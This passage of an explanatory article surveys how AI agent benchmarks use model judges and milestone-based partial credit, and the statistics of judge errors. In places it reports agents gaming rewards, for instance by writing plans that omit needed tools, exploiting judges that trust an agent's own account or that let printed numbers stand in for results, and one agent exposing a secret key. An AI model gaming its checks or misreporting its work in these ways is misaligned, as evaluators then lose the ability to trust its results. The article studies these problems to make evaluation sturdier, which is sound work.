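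Most of the benefit came from finding and reading the right files. For OpenHands, agreement was 65% when the judge could only ask the model about a requirement. It rose to 76% with a map of the project, 82% with the ability to read files and 90% with a tool for locating the relevant ones. A memory of earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because one mistake could lead to others.

Zhuge and colleagues also compare the share of requirements that each judge marked as met, but this can be misleading. For OpenHands, the judge with tools came within 0.27 percentage points of the experts' figure. The judge without tools came equally close when it received a record of the agent's steps, but it agreed with the experts on only 71% of individual requirements, because the number it wrongly marked as met nearly equalled the number it wrongly marked as unmet.

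### Where access helps

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges with and without tools on 516 trajectories from 155 tasks. The tasks involve searching the web, managing files and databases, and editing office documents. For all but the search tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state of the environment so that the judge could inspect it.

With access, the average F1 rose from 59.0 to 72.4 for GPT-5-mini and from 64.5 to 77.3 for DeepSeek-V3.2. But F1 is a poor measure here for the same reason as in *trajectory-judge*. A judge that passed every run would score about 67 on the presentation tasks, while GPT-5-mini without tools scored 45 even though it could partly tell good runs from bad.

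The published error rates allow a comparison closer to paired discrimination, although the successful and failed runs are not matched pairs. The table gives the share of successes that the judge passed minus the share of failures that it passed, so 0 means the judge didn't distinguish between them. In the search tasks, the labels apply to single items in an answer instead of whole runs.

| Task | GPT-5-mini, without → with access | DeepSeek-V3.2, without → with access | Failures passed with access (GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek) |
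|---|---|---|---|
| Broad web search | 0.23 → 0.41 | 0.26 → 0.42 | 18%, 41% |
| Deep web search | 0.23 → 0.35 | 0.30 → 0.47 | 37%, 36% |
| Files | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.20 → 0.42 | 38%, 49% |
| Databases | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.19 → 0.37 | 35%, 57% |
| Presentations | 0.19 → 0.56 | 0.35 → 0.68 | 16%, 11% |
| Text documents | 0.06 → 0.44 | 0.36 → 0.56 | 28%, 28% |
| Spreadsheets | 0.28 → 0.67 | 0.39 → 0.60 | 9%, 19% |

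Access helped both judges on every kind of task. GPT-5-mini gained most on office documents, probably because a list of clicks and keystrokes shows little of what the finished document looks like. Each set has only 24 to 42 runs, so the exact figures are uncertain. The labels for broad web search are weaker evidence because they come from a majority vote of six models.

Some of the improvement came from rejecting fewer successes, not from catching more failures. With access, DeepSeek rejected 9% of successes on the file tasks, down from 30%, but it still passed about half of the failures. On deep web search, it passed 36% of failures with access and 21% without.

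The judge often had the right evidence and still reached the wrong verdict. One task was to move every file with duplicate content to a new folder, but the agent left one copy of each in place. The judge compared the files, noted that the instruction could mean all copies, and accepted the agent's version as "defensible". A more precise criterion, such as "no file with a duplicate remains in the original folder", might have prevented this error. Shi and colleagues attribute about 56% of DeepSeek's errors on file tasks to misreading a tool's output, 37% to faulty reasoning from correct evidence, and only about 5% to failing to use a tool.

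Shi and colleagues' results don't quite support their claim that judges with tools consistently beat the best judges without them. Gemini 3 Pro without tools had an average F1 of 75.1, higher than GPT-5-mini with tools. Tools also made some judges worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5's F1 on file tasks fell from 69.8 to 62.7, and GPT-5-mini's on broad web search fell from 60.8 to 51.1 when it used a different agent framework.

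More information can also make judging worse when the judge has no tools. *AgentJudgeBench*, which tests judges of agents' tool calls, reports that showing the judges the correct answer lowered their agreement with the reference verdicts by 1.5 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This may be because the judges rely too much on the supplied answer and reject valid alternatives.

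### The cost of looking

A fuller view usually takes longer, but it doesn't always cost much more. In *trajectory-judge*, checking every step took 10.4 seconds per run, compared with 3.5 for reading only the reply. For the three coding agents, Zhuge and colleagues spent $30.58 and 118 minutes on the judge with tools, and $29.63 and 11 minutes on the judge without them. The costs were similar because the judge with tools selected the files it needed, while the other read far more than necessary. The experts took 86.5 hours, at an estimated cost of about $1,300.

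Shi and colleagues report that having the judge inspect a live environment costs substantially more, and for budget reasons they tested only two models on the full benchmark. Each desktop run needed its own cloud machine, and they had to exclude tasks whose final state varied between replays. Raising the limit on the judge's investigation turns improved its F1, with the largest gains when the limit was low, so a moderate limit may provide most of the benefit.

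## How benchmarks turn progress into hard milestones

To give partial credit, benchmark designers have to replace "how far did the agent get?" with questions that have definite answers. Some write a program to check each milestone. Others have a model read the record of the run and judge each milestone yes or no. A few have a judge give a graded score, which they convert to pass or fail at a set threshold, or let it answer "partial" and count that as "no". Separate verdicts on each milestone show which parts of the task the agent did. The last two methods also produce a yes or no, but the judge still has to decide how much progress is enough.

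### Milestones that a program checks

*OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab, 2026), a separate project from *OSWorld-Pro*, has 108 desktop tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. The original OSWorld scored each task only as a pass or fail. XLANG Lab considers this "too coarse for the long-horizon workflows" in the new version, so it gave each task its own checkpoints, about 27 on average.

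In one task, the agent files an expense claim. It has to read the company's guide, find the right amount among receipts and bank records, react to an email that arrives midway, and submit the claim through an old web portal. XLANG Lab hosts its own copies of the email service, the bank and the portal, so a program can read their data when the run ends and check what the claim contains.

The program compares the final state with all the checkpoints, so the agent can take any route but gets no credit for a correct entry that it later overwrites. A judge reading the log might well credit that entry. The final state better measures what the user receives, but the log shows more about what the agent was able to do.

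Some checkpoints need judgment, such as whether an edited picture meets the visual requirements, so a model assesses them by answering a list of yes/no questions. Its answers contribute 11.5% of the total score and at most half of any task's score. XLANG Lab tests each judge prompt on correct final states and on incorrect ones that are easily confused with them, and accepts the prompt only if the judge is consistently accurate. As in the experiments with planted faults, a judge that approves every result would fail these tests.

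### Milestones that a model judges from the record

Programs like these need access to the end state and a good deal of engineering. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) have a model read the log instead. Their benchmark, DeepRed, consists of ten capture-the-flag challenges, security exercises in which the player must take control of a practice machine and find a hidden text, the flag. In preliminary tests, no agent obtained the final flag in any challenge, so a pass/fail score would have given every agent zero. Al-Kaswan and colleagues call this "a low-resolution signal".

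Al-Kaswan and colleagues took the milestones from solutions that people had published online. Each milestone is an outcome, such as gaining initial access to the machine, and agents can use any tool to reach it. The score is the share of milestones reached, and ten agents averaged between 5% and 35%. The method partly determined the choice of tasks, because a challenge was included only if it had a published solution and recognisable stages.

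Four people labelled 60 runs to test whether the milestones were clear, with two people labelling each run. They agreed well (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.819, mean kappa of 0.78). Raters often needed several hours for each of the first runs, and a little under an hour for later ones.

The automatic version has two stages because the logs are long. One model summarises the log, and a second uses the summary to label each milestone. The table gives the mean kappa between people and each combination of models.

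| Model that wrote the summary | Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Judge: Gemini 3 Flash | Judge: Grok 4.1 Fast | Judge: GPT 4.1 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| GPT 4.1 Nano | 0.38 | 0.66 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.26 | −0.31 | −0.33 | −0.11 |

The best combination comes close to the level of agreement between people. Its kappa would probably be a little lower on new runs, because it was the highest of twelve combinations tested on the same 60 runs.

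The summary mattered at least as much as the judge. On the same milestones and runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6's kappa fell from 0.72 to −0.26 when a different model wrote the summary. Al-Kaswan and colleagues suggest that weak summaries erase or distort the evidence. If evidence were only erased, a judge would answer "no" everywhere, and kappa would be about 0. With values near −0.3, either those summaries were badly misleading or the pipeline had some other fault.

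The summarising model also reads the agent's own notes because they help explain what the agent was trying to do. The agent writes these notes every five steps, recording its current hypothesis and next actions. Judges of web agents often accepted such accounts as fact, and a test without the notes would show whether the summarising model does too.

### A tree of requirements

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) also uses a model to judge yes/no requirements, but on a much larger scale. The agent has to reproduce the results of a machine-learning paper from scratch, without the original code. For each of 20 papers, the researchers worked with one of its authors to write a tree of requirements. The top of the tree is the reproduction of the whole paper, which is divided into smaller and smaller parts until each end point, or leaf, is a single requirement that an expert could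 check in less than 15 minutes. The trees have 8,316 leaves in total, and the agent never sees them.

Some leaves check whether the code appears to implement a method correctly, some whether an experiment ran, and some whether the result matches the paper's. The last kind alone would be enough to define success, but the researchers added the others to give an agent credit for work towards a result it doesn't reach.

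The researchers compared several judges' grades with human grades for attempts at five papers. The table shows the F1 scores for o3-mini, the model they chose as the judge, and leaf counts summed across the papers.

| Requirement | Leaves | Judge's F1 | F1 of random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code appears correct | 3,674 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| The experiment ran | 4,076 | 0.82 | 0.48 |
| The result matches | 566 | 0.94 | 0.46 |

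The judge was most reliable on results and least reliable on code. All five models tested did best on results, so this is probably not specific to o3-mini. The judge can read a result in an output file, but it has to infer what unexecuted code would do. Starace and colleagues accept that nobody can fully determine whether code is correct without running it. The models tested are now old, and a newer judge would probably score higher on all three kinds of leaf.

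The choice of milestones also changes what the benchmark measures. A cheaper version of *PaperBench* grades only the rubric leaves about code. An agent using o1 scored 43.4% on this version and 24.4% on the full one, and its scores on the two had a correlation of only 0.48. The cheaper version therefore gives credit mostly for work that looks right, and relies on the judge where the judge is least reliable.

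Easy early milestones can also make an agent look closer to finishing than it is. In a longer run on a few of the papers, o1 was ahead of people with doctoral training in the first hours, but its score barely rose after the first hour, and they overtook it after about a day. Starace and colleagues suggest that the agent was good at writing a lot of code quickly but not at improving it.

### Cutting a graded score at a pass mark

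*AgencyBench* (2026) scores each task from 0 to 10 and counts it as passed at 60% or more. A program computes the score where there is a definite right answer, and a model judge scores qualities such as the look of a game or web page. Four experts also scored 50 tasks, and the judge's scores agreed with theirs (kappa 0.93).

That is very high agreement, but it doesn't show how often the judge and the experts disagreed about whether a run passed. A judge that scores one point too low will still pass a run that deserves a 9 but will fail one that deserves a 6. The reliability of the pass rate therefore depends on how many runs score close to 6.

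A pass mark also lets a strength offset a serious weakness. For visual tasks, the score is the average of two ratings, one from a judge that reads text and one from a judge that looks at images. If the text judge gives 8 and the image judge gives 4, the run passes with an average of 6, even though the page may look badly wrong. Separate milestones would reveal the visual problem.

*MCP-Bench* (2025), which tests agents that use many tools, tries to tie each grade to the number of requirements met. The judge's instructions say that an agent meeting 19 of 20 requirements should get a 9, 16 of 20 an 8, 12 of 20 a 6, and 8 of 20 a 4. This is clearer than asking for a general impression, but it discards information, because the evaluator sees only an 8 and cannot tell which four requirements the agent missed. If the judge also has to decide what counts as one requirement, two judges can give different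 scores because they divide the same task differently.

Evaluators can report a benchmark's original scores instead of setting a pass mark. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) collected tasks from 18 benchmarks to study how well agents manage their time. Eleven of the benchmarks define success and failure, and *AgentTime* uses those definitions as published. For the other seven, it reports the original scores without adding a pass mark. This makes the results harder to combine into one figure, but it avoids presenting an arbitrary cutoff as a fact about the agent. Any measure based on solved tasks depends on what counts as solved. This includes METR's time horizons, which compare the tasks agents can solve with the time people need for them.

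### Counting "partial" as "no"

*ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to reward an agent during training. The judge answers YES, PARTIAL or NO on whether the agent's answer is complete, whether its claims match the tool results, and whether those results contain enough evidence for the task. PARTIAL applies when at least half the items, but not all, are satisfactory, or when everything is present but has a meaningful defect. The reward counts only YES, so it treats an answer with nine of ten requested items as incomplete, just like an answer with none.

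Confusing PARTIAL with NO therefore doesn't change the reward. The judge still has to distinguish a complete answer from a nearly complete one, which may be the hardest part. The PARTIAL label might help by giving the judge a label for unfinished work that it might otherwise pass.

On 100 runs that people had labelled, the judge used by Yue and colleagues agreed with them on 89% of verdicts about completeness, 83% about faithfulness to the tool results and 81% about the evidence. The researchers calculated all these figures after merging PARTIAL with NO, and they didn't compare the judge with one that had only two labels. They also don't report the share of YES labels, so readers can't correct the agreement for chance.

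The judge's prompt has a strict rule about unfinished work: "Honest failure reporting may be faithful, but it is not task completion." Such a rule is useful in a benchmark too, because a polite and accurate explanation of why the agent stopped can easily look like progress.

### Weights

Someone also has to decide how much each yes-or-no milestone is worth. *PaperBench* arranges its milestones in a tree, and people weighted every branch by its importance relative to its siblings, regardless of difficulty. A parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, so a leaf's value depends on every branch above it. Suppose one branch has a weight of 1 and a single leaf, while the next has a weight of 3 and ten equal leaves. The single leaf is worth 25% of the score and each of the ten is worth 7.5%. If all eleven leaves were in one branch with equal weights, each would be worth about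 9%.

How much a leaf counts toward the final score also depends on its paper. The smallest tree has 69 leaves and the largest has 1,963, but every paper counts equally in the final average. An average leaf in the smallest tree therefore counts about 28 times as much as one in the largest. Starace and colleagues acknowledge that "there exist many different realizations of our paper rubrics which are no less valid". Even if their judge grades every leaf correctly, the total will still reflect one group's view of what matters.

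*TheAgentCompany* (2024), a benchmark of office work, gives extra weight to finishing. Its score for a task is

$$S_{\text{partial}} = 0.5 \cdot \frac{\text{points earned}}{\text{total points}} + 0.5 \cdot S_{\text{full}}$$

where $S_{\text{full}}$ is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. The stated aim is to reward partial work while "strongly incentivizing full task completion".

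On a task with five checkpoints worth one point each, an agent that passes four scores 0.5 × 4/5, or 0.40, and an agent that passes all five scores 1. The first four checkpoints passed add 0.10 each and the fifth adds 0.60, regardless of the order. This fits the view that a nearly finished task may be of little use, but it also means that if a grader wrongly fails one checkpoint in a finished run, the score falls from 1 to 0.40. Some checkpoints are not hard milestones, because an agent can earn part of their points.

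A score that combines full completion with partial credit can hide large differences between agents. If a benchmark halves the points earned on unfinished tasks, an agent that finishes three tasks out of ten and earns nothing on the others averages 0.30. An agent that finishes none but earns 60% of the points on every task also averages 0.30. Someone choosing an agent would want to know which of these results it had.

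*WebArena-Pro* (2026) scores partial progress and final success separately. The partial score is the share of yes/no requirements met, and a task counts as a success only if all of them are met. Some requirements have prerequisites and fail automatically if a prerequisite fails. An agent that puts the wrong product in the cart would get no credit for placing the order, assuming the order requirement depends on having the right product.

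Prerequisites prevent credit for later steps that are worthless without the earlier ones, and Starace and colleagues suggest them as an improvement to their own trees. Prerequisites also magnify the effect of grading errors. If four requirements form a chain and the grader wrongly fails the first, a perfect run scores 0 instead of the 0.75 it would get without prerequisites.

The values in one training reward are also arbitrary. Yue and colleagues score an answer −0.5 if it honestly reports that the tools failed, but 0 if the agent had enough evidence and misrepresented it. This may push the agent to keep looking for evidence, but few users would prefer the misrepresentation to the honest report.

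### The same runs with different scores

*OSWorld 2.0* reports both full completion and the weighted share of checkpoints met, so it shows how much the scoring rule matters. The last column of the table applies *TheAgentCompany*'s formula to the published averages. "Batched" means the agent could send several actions at once.

| Agent | Tasks fully completed | Checkpoint score | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
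| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 37.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 33.6% |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one action at a time | 13.9% | 49.1% | 31.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, one action at a time | 8.3% | 41.5% | 24.9% |
| MiniMax M3, one action at a time | 4.6% | 22.3% | 13.5% |

The best agent's result could therefore be reported as 21%, 38% or 55% without any change in what it did. All three figures are correct, but a checkpoint score from one benchmark is not comparable with a completion rate from another. Claude Opus 4.8 completes 83.5% of tasks on OSWorld-Verified, a version of the older benchmark. The comparable figure for the new tasks is the 20.6% completion rate. Using the 54.8% checkpoint score would make them look much easier than they are.

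The choice of score can also change how agents rank. GPT-5.5 scores slightly higher than the batched Opus 4.7 on checkpoints but completes fewer tasks. Assuming that completed tasks score 100% on checkpoints, GPT-5.5 averaged about 42% on the tasks it didn't complete, and Opus 4.7 about 38%. XLANG Lab concludes that Claude Opus has a real advantage in turning progress into finished tasks.

That conclusion is weakly supported for Opus 4.7. Its lead over GPT-5.5 is five or six tasks. When it took one action at a time, its checkpoint score was almost the same, but its completion rate fell to 13.9%, close to GPT-5.5's. The lead may come from the way it sent its actions, or from chance.

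Neither score can replace the other on long tasks. For tasks that take people more than 163 minutes, every agent in XLANG Lab's analysis had a completion rate of zero, even though partial scores stayed high. A reader who saw only the partial scores might expect some of this work to be usable, while one who saw only the completion rate might think the agents had done nothing.

### What makes a milestone hard

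A yes/no format is not enough to make a milestone hard. "Did the agent make good progress on the claim?" is a yes/no question, but it doesn't define good progress. The table shows how some weak milestones for the expense claim could be rewritten. These examples are illustrations, not checkpoints from the benchmark.

| Weak milestone | Problem | Harder version |
|---|---|---|
| The agent understands the expense guide | Nobody can observe it | The claim has the account code that the guide requires |
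| The agent enters the amount and attaches the receipt | It combines two objectives | One milestone for the amount, another for the receipt |
| The agent looks up the amount on the bank's website | It prescribes a route | The claim shows the correct amount |
| The agent says that it has submitted the claim | A false statement satisfies it | The portal lists the claim as submitted |
| The agent completes the steps in its plan | The agent chooses its own test | The evaluator writes the list before the run |

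*OSWorld-Pro* similarly gives each subgoal a single objective that an agent can't partly fulfil. The preference for checking results rather than the agent's route agrees with Anthropic's advice to grade what the agent produced. That advice is harder to follow for milestones in the middle of a task than for the final outcome, because an intermediate state is itself part of the route.

DeepRed takes its milestones from published solutions, which may describe only one route through a challenge. An agent that finds another route could miss several milestones and still reach the flag. Al-Kaswan and colleagues recommend a separate list of milestones for each route. They saw no such cases when they graded runs by hand, but this isn't very reassuring, since most runs stopped well before the end and had little chance to reveal another route.

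Before XLANG Lab releases a task, two people carry it out from start to finish and then several strong agents attempt it, to look for solutions that the task's author hadn't thought of. The researchers also look for correct work that loses points, for example because of a harmless difference in formatting. They then loosen the check, make the instruction more precise or remove the task. This takes a lot of work, but milestones that nobody has tested on real runs are mostly guesses about how agents will behave.

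### Milestones that are easy to game

An agent can also reach a milestone without doing the work it represents. In XLANG Lab's example, a task asks for the shortest walking route. If the grading program checks only the places along the way, a driving route gets full credit. To find such gaps, the researchers inspect tasks by hand, read agents' runs and have coding agents write tests for ways to earn points without doing the work. They also check that each milestone represents meaningful progress, since an agent can often open the right files without getting closer to the goal.

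*PaperBench* guards against invented results by copying the agent's work to a fresh machine and running it there, so a file of numbers that the agent typed in beforehand doesn't count as a reproduced result. But a program that prints the paper's numbers would produce new output on the fresh machine, and the judge doesn't see the source code when it grades whether results match. The judge does see the code when it grades whether an experiment ran, so those leaves might expose the trick. Starace and colleagues say they cannot rule out loopholes in so many requirements.

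The clearest evidence that rewarding partial progress can do harm comes from training. Yue and colleagues reward their agent for making a sound plan and carrying it out, as well as for the final answer. The agent has to list tools it has found, put them in a valid order and then call them in that order. Since the agent writes the plan, it can leave out a tool the task requires, follow the plan perfectly and still fail. To avoid rewarding this, they multiply the planning reward by the answer's score, limited to between 0 and 1, so a plan earns nothing when the answer is bad.

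They trained versions of the agent with and without this safeguard and tested them on ToolBench, a set of 765 tool-using tasks. The full method succeeded on 49.7% of tasks. Success fell to 44.6% without any reward for planning, and to 40.6% with the planning reward but no safeguard. Rewarding milestones that the agent could set for itself was apparently worse than rewarding none. On a second benchmark, the version without the safeguard did slightly better than the version without the planning reward, 20% to 18%, but that is a difference of one task out of 50. Training results also vary by chance, so the four-point difference on ToolBench is only suggestive.

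A milestone can miss something important even when the agent reaches it honestly. In one *OSWorld 2.0* run, the agent uploaded a software project to a shared site, as the user had asked, but exposed a secret access key in one of the files. A check that the project is on the site would still pass. XLANG Lab uses separate safety checks for harmful side effects on some of the tasks, because a list of goals doesn't cover them. In about a third of tasks, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the user interface, for example by extracting data directly from a web page's internal state. Whether that is a clever shortcut or a failure depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure.

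## The statistics of milestones

Hard milestones replace one large verdict with many small ones, each of which can be wrong. How much these errors matter depends on whether the evaluator averages the verdicts, requires all of them to be "yes", or multiplies pass rates together.

### What judge errors do to a pass rate

Suppose a share $p$ of runs or milestones really passed. The judge's sensitivity, $s$, is another name for its recall. Its specificity, $c$, is the share of true failures that it fails, or one minus the false-alarm rate. On average, the judge reports a pass rate of

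$$p_{\text{obs}} = s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)$$

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity $s$ of 0.9 and a specificity $c$ of 0.8. An agent that really passes 30% of the time would appear to pass 41%, and one that passes 50% would appear to pass 55%. The true gap of 20 points shrinks to 14 because the judge's errors multiply every gap by $s + c - 1$, here 0.7. Statisticians call this factor Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. A J of 0.7 is realistic, since GPT-4o's error rates on the web runs in AgentRewardBench give about the same value. An evaluator needs a little over twice as many runs to detect the 14-point gap as to detect the 20-point one.

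The same judge overstates low pass rates and understates high ones. False passes and false failures cancel when the true rate is $(1-c)/(2-s-c)$, or 67% in this example. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a similar case in which the judge overstates every true rate below 75%. An imperfect judge will therefore usually overstate agents' pass rates on a hard benchmark, where most attempts fail.

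An evaluator who knows $s$ and $c$ can reverse the distortion:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. It turns the 41% back into 30%. The evaluator has to estimate $s$ and $c$ from runs that people have also graded, and dividing by J magnifies any error in those estimates. With 100 human-labelled successes and 100 human-labelled failures, the 95% interval around the corrected 30% is about 8 points either way, even if the judge grades an unlimited number of other runs. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then using the remaining labels on whichever kind of run adds more uncertainty. When most runs fail, that usually means labelling more failures. In this example, 150 failures and 50 successes would narrow the interval to about 7 points either way.

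But if people graded 200 random runs by the agent without using the judge, the interval would be about 6 points either way. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge is more precise than human grading alone, and with a J of 0.7 it can easily be less precise. The correction is more useful if the evaluator can reuse the same human labels for many agents, which requires the judge to make the same errors on all of them.

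### Errors that differ between agents

If a judge with a positive J has the same error rates on two agents, it shrinks the gap between their measured success rates but keeps them in the right order, apart from chance. Different error rates can reverse the order. Suppose agent A succeeds in 50% of runs and agent B in 45%, and the judge passes 90% of the successes of both. It passes 10% of A's failures but 30% of B's, perhaps because B describes its failures more confidently. A then scores 50% and B scores 57%. Grading more runs reduces the random error but not this bias, so the evaluator becomes more certain of the wrong order.

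Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this, though with exam questions rather than agent runs. Two judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a test with known correct answers. On biology, Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points ahead, but one judge, Mistral Large, graded it 12.7 points behind. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's, so it barely distinguished Gemma's right answers from the wrong ones.

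Applying one shared correction to both models made matters worse, and put Gemma 33 points behind with an interval that excluded zero. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed the false certainty, but the interval ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead. The best method started from the human labels for each model and used the judge only to adjust them:

$$\hat{p} = \bar{y} + \lambda\,(\bar{j}_{\text{all}} - \bar{j}_{\text{labelled}})$$

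$\bar{y}$ is the pass rate according to human labels on the labelled sample, and the two $\bar{j}$ terms are the judge's pass rates on the unlabelled answers and on the labelled sample. The weight $\lambda$ falls towards zero as the judge gets worse, so a useless judge doesn't change the human estimate. This estimator, PPI++, put Gemma ahead by about 15 points instead of 5.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, and treating a clear difference as a warning against a shared correction. Finding no clear difference does not make a shared correction safe. On mathematics, the two models were almost exactly tied and the judges' J values did not differ detectably between them, yet both the raw and the shared-correction results showed Gemma behind with apparent confidence.

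Lee and colleagues' defence of a shared correction assumes that a judge's errors depend only on whether the work is correct. This is doubtful for agents, because judges often accept an agent's own account of its work, and agents write those accounts differently. An evaluator comparing agents should therefore have people label some of each agent's runs.

A judge with very low sensitivity causes a different problem, because its flag rate can be far below the true defect rate. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge looking for defects in conversations with transaction agents recognised only about a fifth of the defect patterns. The paper roughly estimates that if such a judge flags one conversation turn in ten, the true defect rate is 29 to 56%. This estimate is only illustrative, because the paper measured recall over defect patterns, while the flag rate counts turns.

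The paper also argues that the absence of flags from a judge puts no limit on the true defect rate. A judge may catch one type of defect every time and another type never, and if the agent's defects are all of the second type, the judge will flag nothing however many turns it reviews. The claim would be too strong if the judge had a 20% chance of catching each defect, since no flags in 1,000 turns would then imply a defect rate below about 1.5%.

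### Repeated verdicts and panels

Evaluators often ask a judge the same question several times and take the majority answer. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) does this for every milestone in its tests of conversational agents. Each milestone is a short statement, such as "Agent should enable Wifi", and the judge decides from the record whether the agent achieved it.

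Voting over a judge's repeated answers about a milestone makes its usual answer more stable, so voting helps only if that answer is correct. If each answer has an independent 80% chance of being right, the majority of three is right about 90% of the time. If the judge misunderstands the milestone and each answer has only a 20% chance of being right, the majority is right about 10% of the time.

Chong and colleagues also use the repeated answers to show where the judge is inconsistent. If the judge says "yes" to milestone $j$ in a share $z_j$ of its answers, the expected progress on a task with $n$ milestones is the average of the $z_j$, and its variance is

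$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{j=1}^{n} z_j(1-z_j)$$

If the judge's answers split evenly on one of five milestones and are unanimous on the rest, the standard deviation is 0.1, or half a milestone. The formula treats the milestones as independent. Chong and colleagues interpret zero variance as high confidence. In an airline task where the judge consistently marked one milestone as missed, they read the runs and found that the agent had failed to cancel a reservation. They had to read the runs to confirm the verdict, because a judge that misunderstood the milestone in the same way every time would also have had zero variance.

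A panel of different models should do better than one model asked repeatedly, since different models might make different mistakes. In practice, many of their mistakes coincide. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\rho$ with one another, the panel's average is about as precise as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower correlation of 0.21 in a panel of ten open-weight models, which still reduces the panel to about 3.5 judges.

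Treating those ten votes as independent understates the variance of the average vote by a factor of about 2.85. A margin of error calculated that way is about 40% too narrow, and it can make a difference between two systems look significant when it isn't. Neither study used agent runs, where the correlations may be higher or lower. A second or third judge probably adds some information, but a unanimous panel can still be wrong, especially when every judge reads the same incomplete log.

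### Averages and strict scores

A strict score, which counts a task only if every milestone is met, is much more sensitive to judging errors than an average. Wang and colleagues' best judge was right about 94.1% of milestones, and their tasks have about nine milestones each. If its errors were independent, it would judge all nine correctly on $0.941^9$, or 58%, of tasks. Suppose an agent completes every milestone and the judge wrongly fails 5.9% of them at random. The agent's average share of milestones met would be scored as 94%, but its strict score would be 58%.

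Wrongly passed milestones rarely offset wrongly failed ones. A run that missed one milestone gets full marks only if the judge wrongly passes that milestone and grades the other eight correctly. With the same error rates, the chance of this is under 4%. An agent that fully completes half its tasks and misses one milestone in each of the others would get a strict score of about 31% instead of 50%.

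Real errors are not independent, so 58% is only a reference point. With the same accuracy on single milestones, the share of tasks without any error could range from 47%, if no task had more than one error, to 94%, if all the errors fell on a few tasks. Some clustering is likely, since a judge that misses the agent saving a file may also reject later milestones that depend on that file. A confusing set of screenshots can affect several verdicts, while a run that stops at the first milestone makes the remaining milestones easy to grade.

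Another figure from Wang and colleagues suggests that the judge's errors within a task are often of the same kind, either wrong passes or wrong failures. The judge's estimate of the share of subgoals completed was off by an average of 7.0 percentage points per task, compared with 4.0 for people. The judge's figure should be well below its 5.9% error rate on single subgoals if wrong passes and wrong failures regularly cancelled out within a task. It is slightly higher, perhaps because tasks with few subgoals count as much as longer ones. Errors of the same kind distort a strict score less than scattered ones, but they make the average share less reliable than it would be if the errors cancelled.

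An agent's successes also cluster within tasks. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 86.7% of the feasible subgoals in *OSWorld-Pro*. If each completion were independent of the others, it would have completed all nine subgoals in about 28% of tasks, but it did so in 77.7%. An agent that gets stuck early misses every later milestone, while one that gets through the difficult part often completes the rest.

Nine milestones in one task contain much less information than nine separate tasks. If all 2,814 subgoals were independent, the margin of error on the 86.7% would be little more than 1 point. If every task were all or nothing, it would be nearly 4 points. The right margin is between these, and an evaluator can estimate it by resampling whole tasks instead of single milestones.

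### Estimating success that is too rare to count

Milestones can also help to estimate how often an agent would complete a task that it almost never completes. Phuong and colleagues proposed a way of doing this in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024). The evaluator divides the task into stages, starts the agent at each stage as if it had completed the earlier ones, and measures how often it passes. The estimate for the whole task is the product of these rates:

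$$P(\text{task}) = P(M_1)\,P(M_2 \mid M_1)\cdots P(M_n \mid M_{n-1})$$

Here $P(M_2 \mid M_1)$ is the chance of reaching the second milestone from a state in which the first is complete.

Suppose a task has five stages and an agent passes each one 40% of the time. Its chance of completing the task is $0.4^5$, or about 1%. An evaluator who makes 100 full runs has a 36% chance of seeing no successes, and the standard error of the estimated completion rate is 0.98 times the true rate. If the evaluator instead runs each stage 20 times and multiplies the five success rates, the relative standard error falls to 0.61 by the usual approximation, or 0.66 by an exact calculation. The chance that any stage has no successes is only about 1 in 5,000. This method also takes 100 stage attempts, while 100 full runs take about 165 if each run stops at its first failure.

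The gain comes from testing the later stages more often. Of 100 full runs, fewer than three on average would reach the fifth stage. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) proves that the product never has a higher variance than the direct estimate when each stage gets as many runs as there are full runs.

The proof assumes that the agent can complete the task only by completing every milestone in order. To test this, Højmark and colleagues chose ten tasks with two to eight milestones each, including several adapted from GAIA, a collection of questions for AI assistants. They deliberately chose tasks in which each step depended on the one before. The agents, which used GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, had to submit an intermediate answer at each milestone, which the researchers graded against a known correct value.

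For each task, the researchers made 100 full runs and 100 attempts at each milestone. They started each later stage from one of the agent's own successful attempts at the previous stage, whereas Phuong and colleagues had used a human-written solution. They graded the full runs under a strict rule, which required the agent to submit every correct value in order, and under a second rule, which counted only the final answer.

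| Task | Every milestone correct, in order | Final answer correct | Milestone estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
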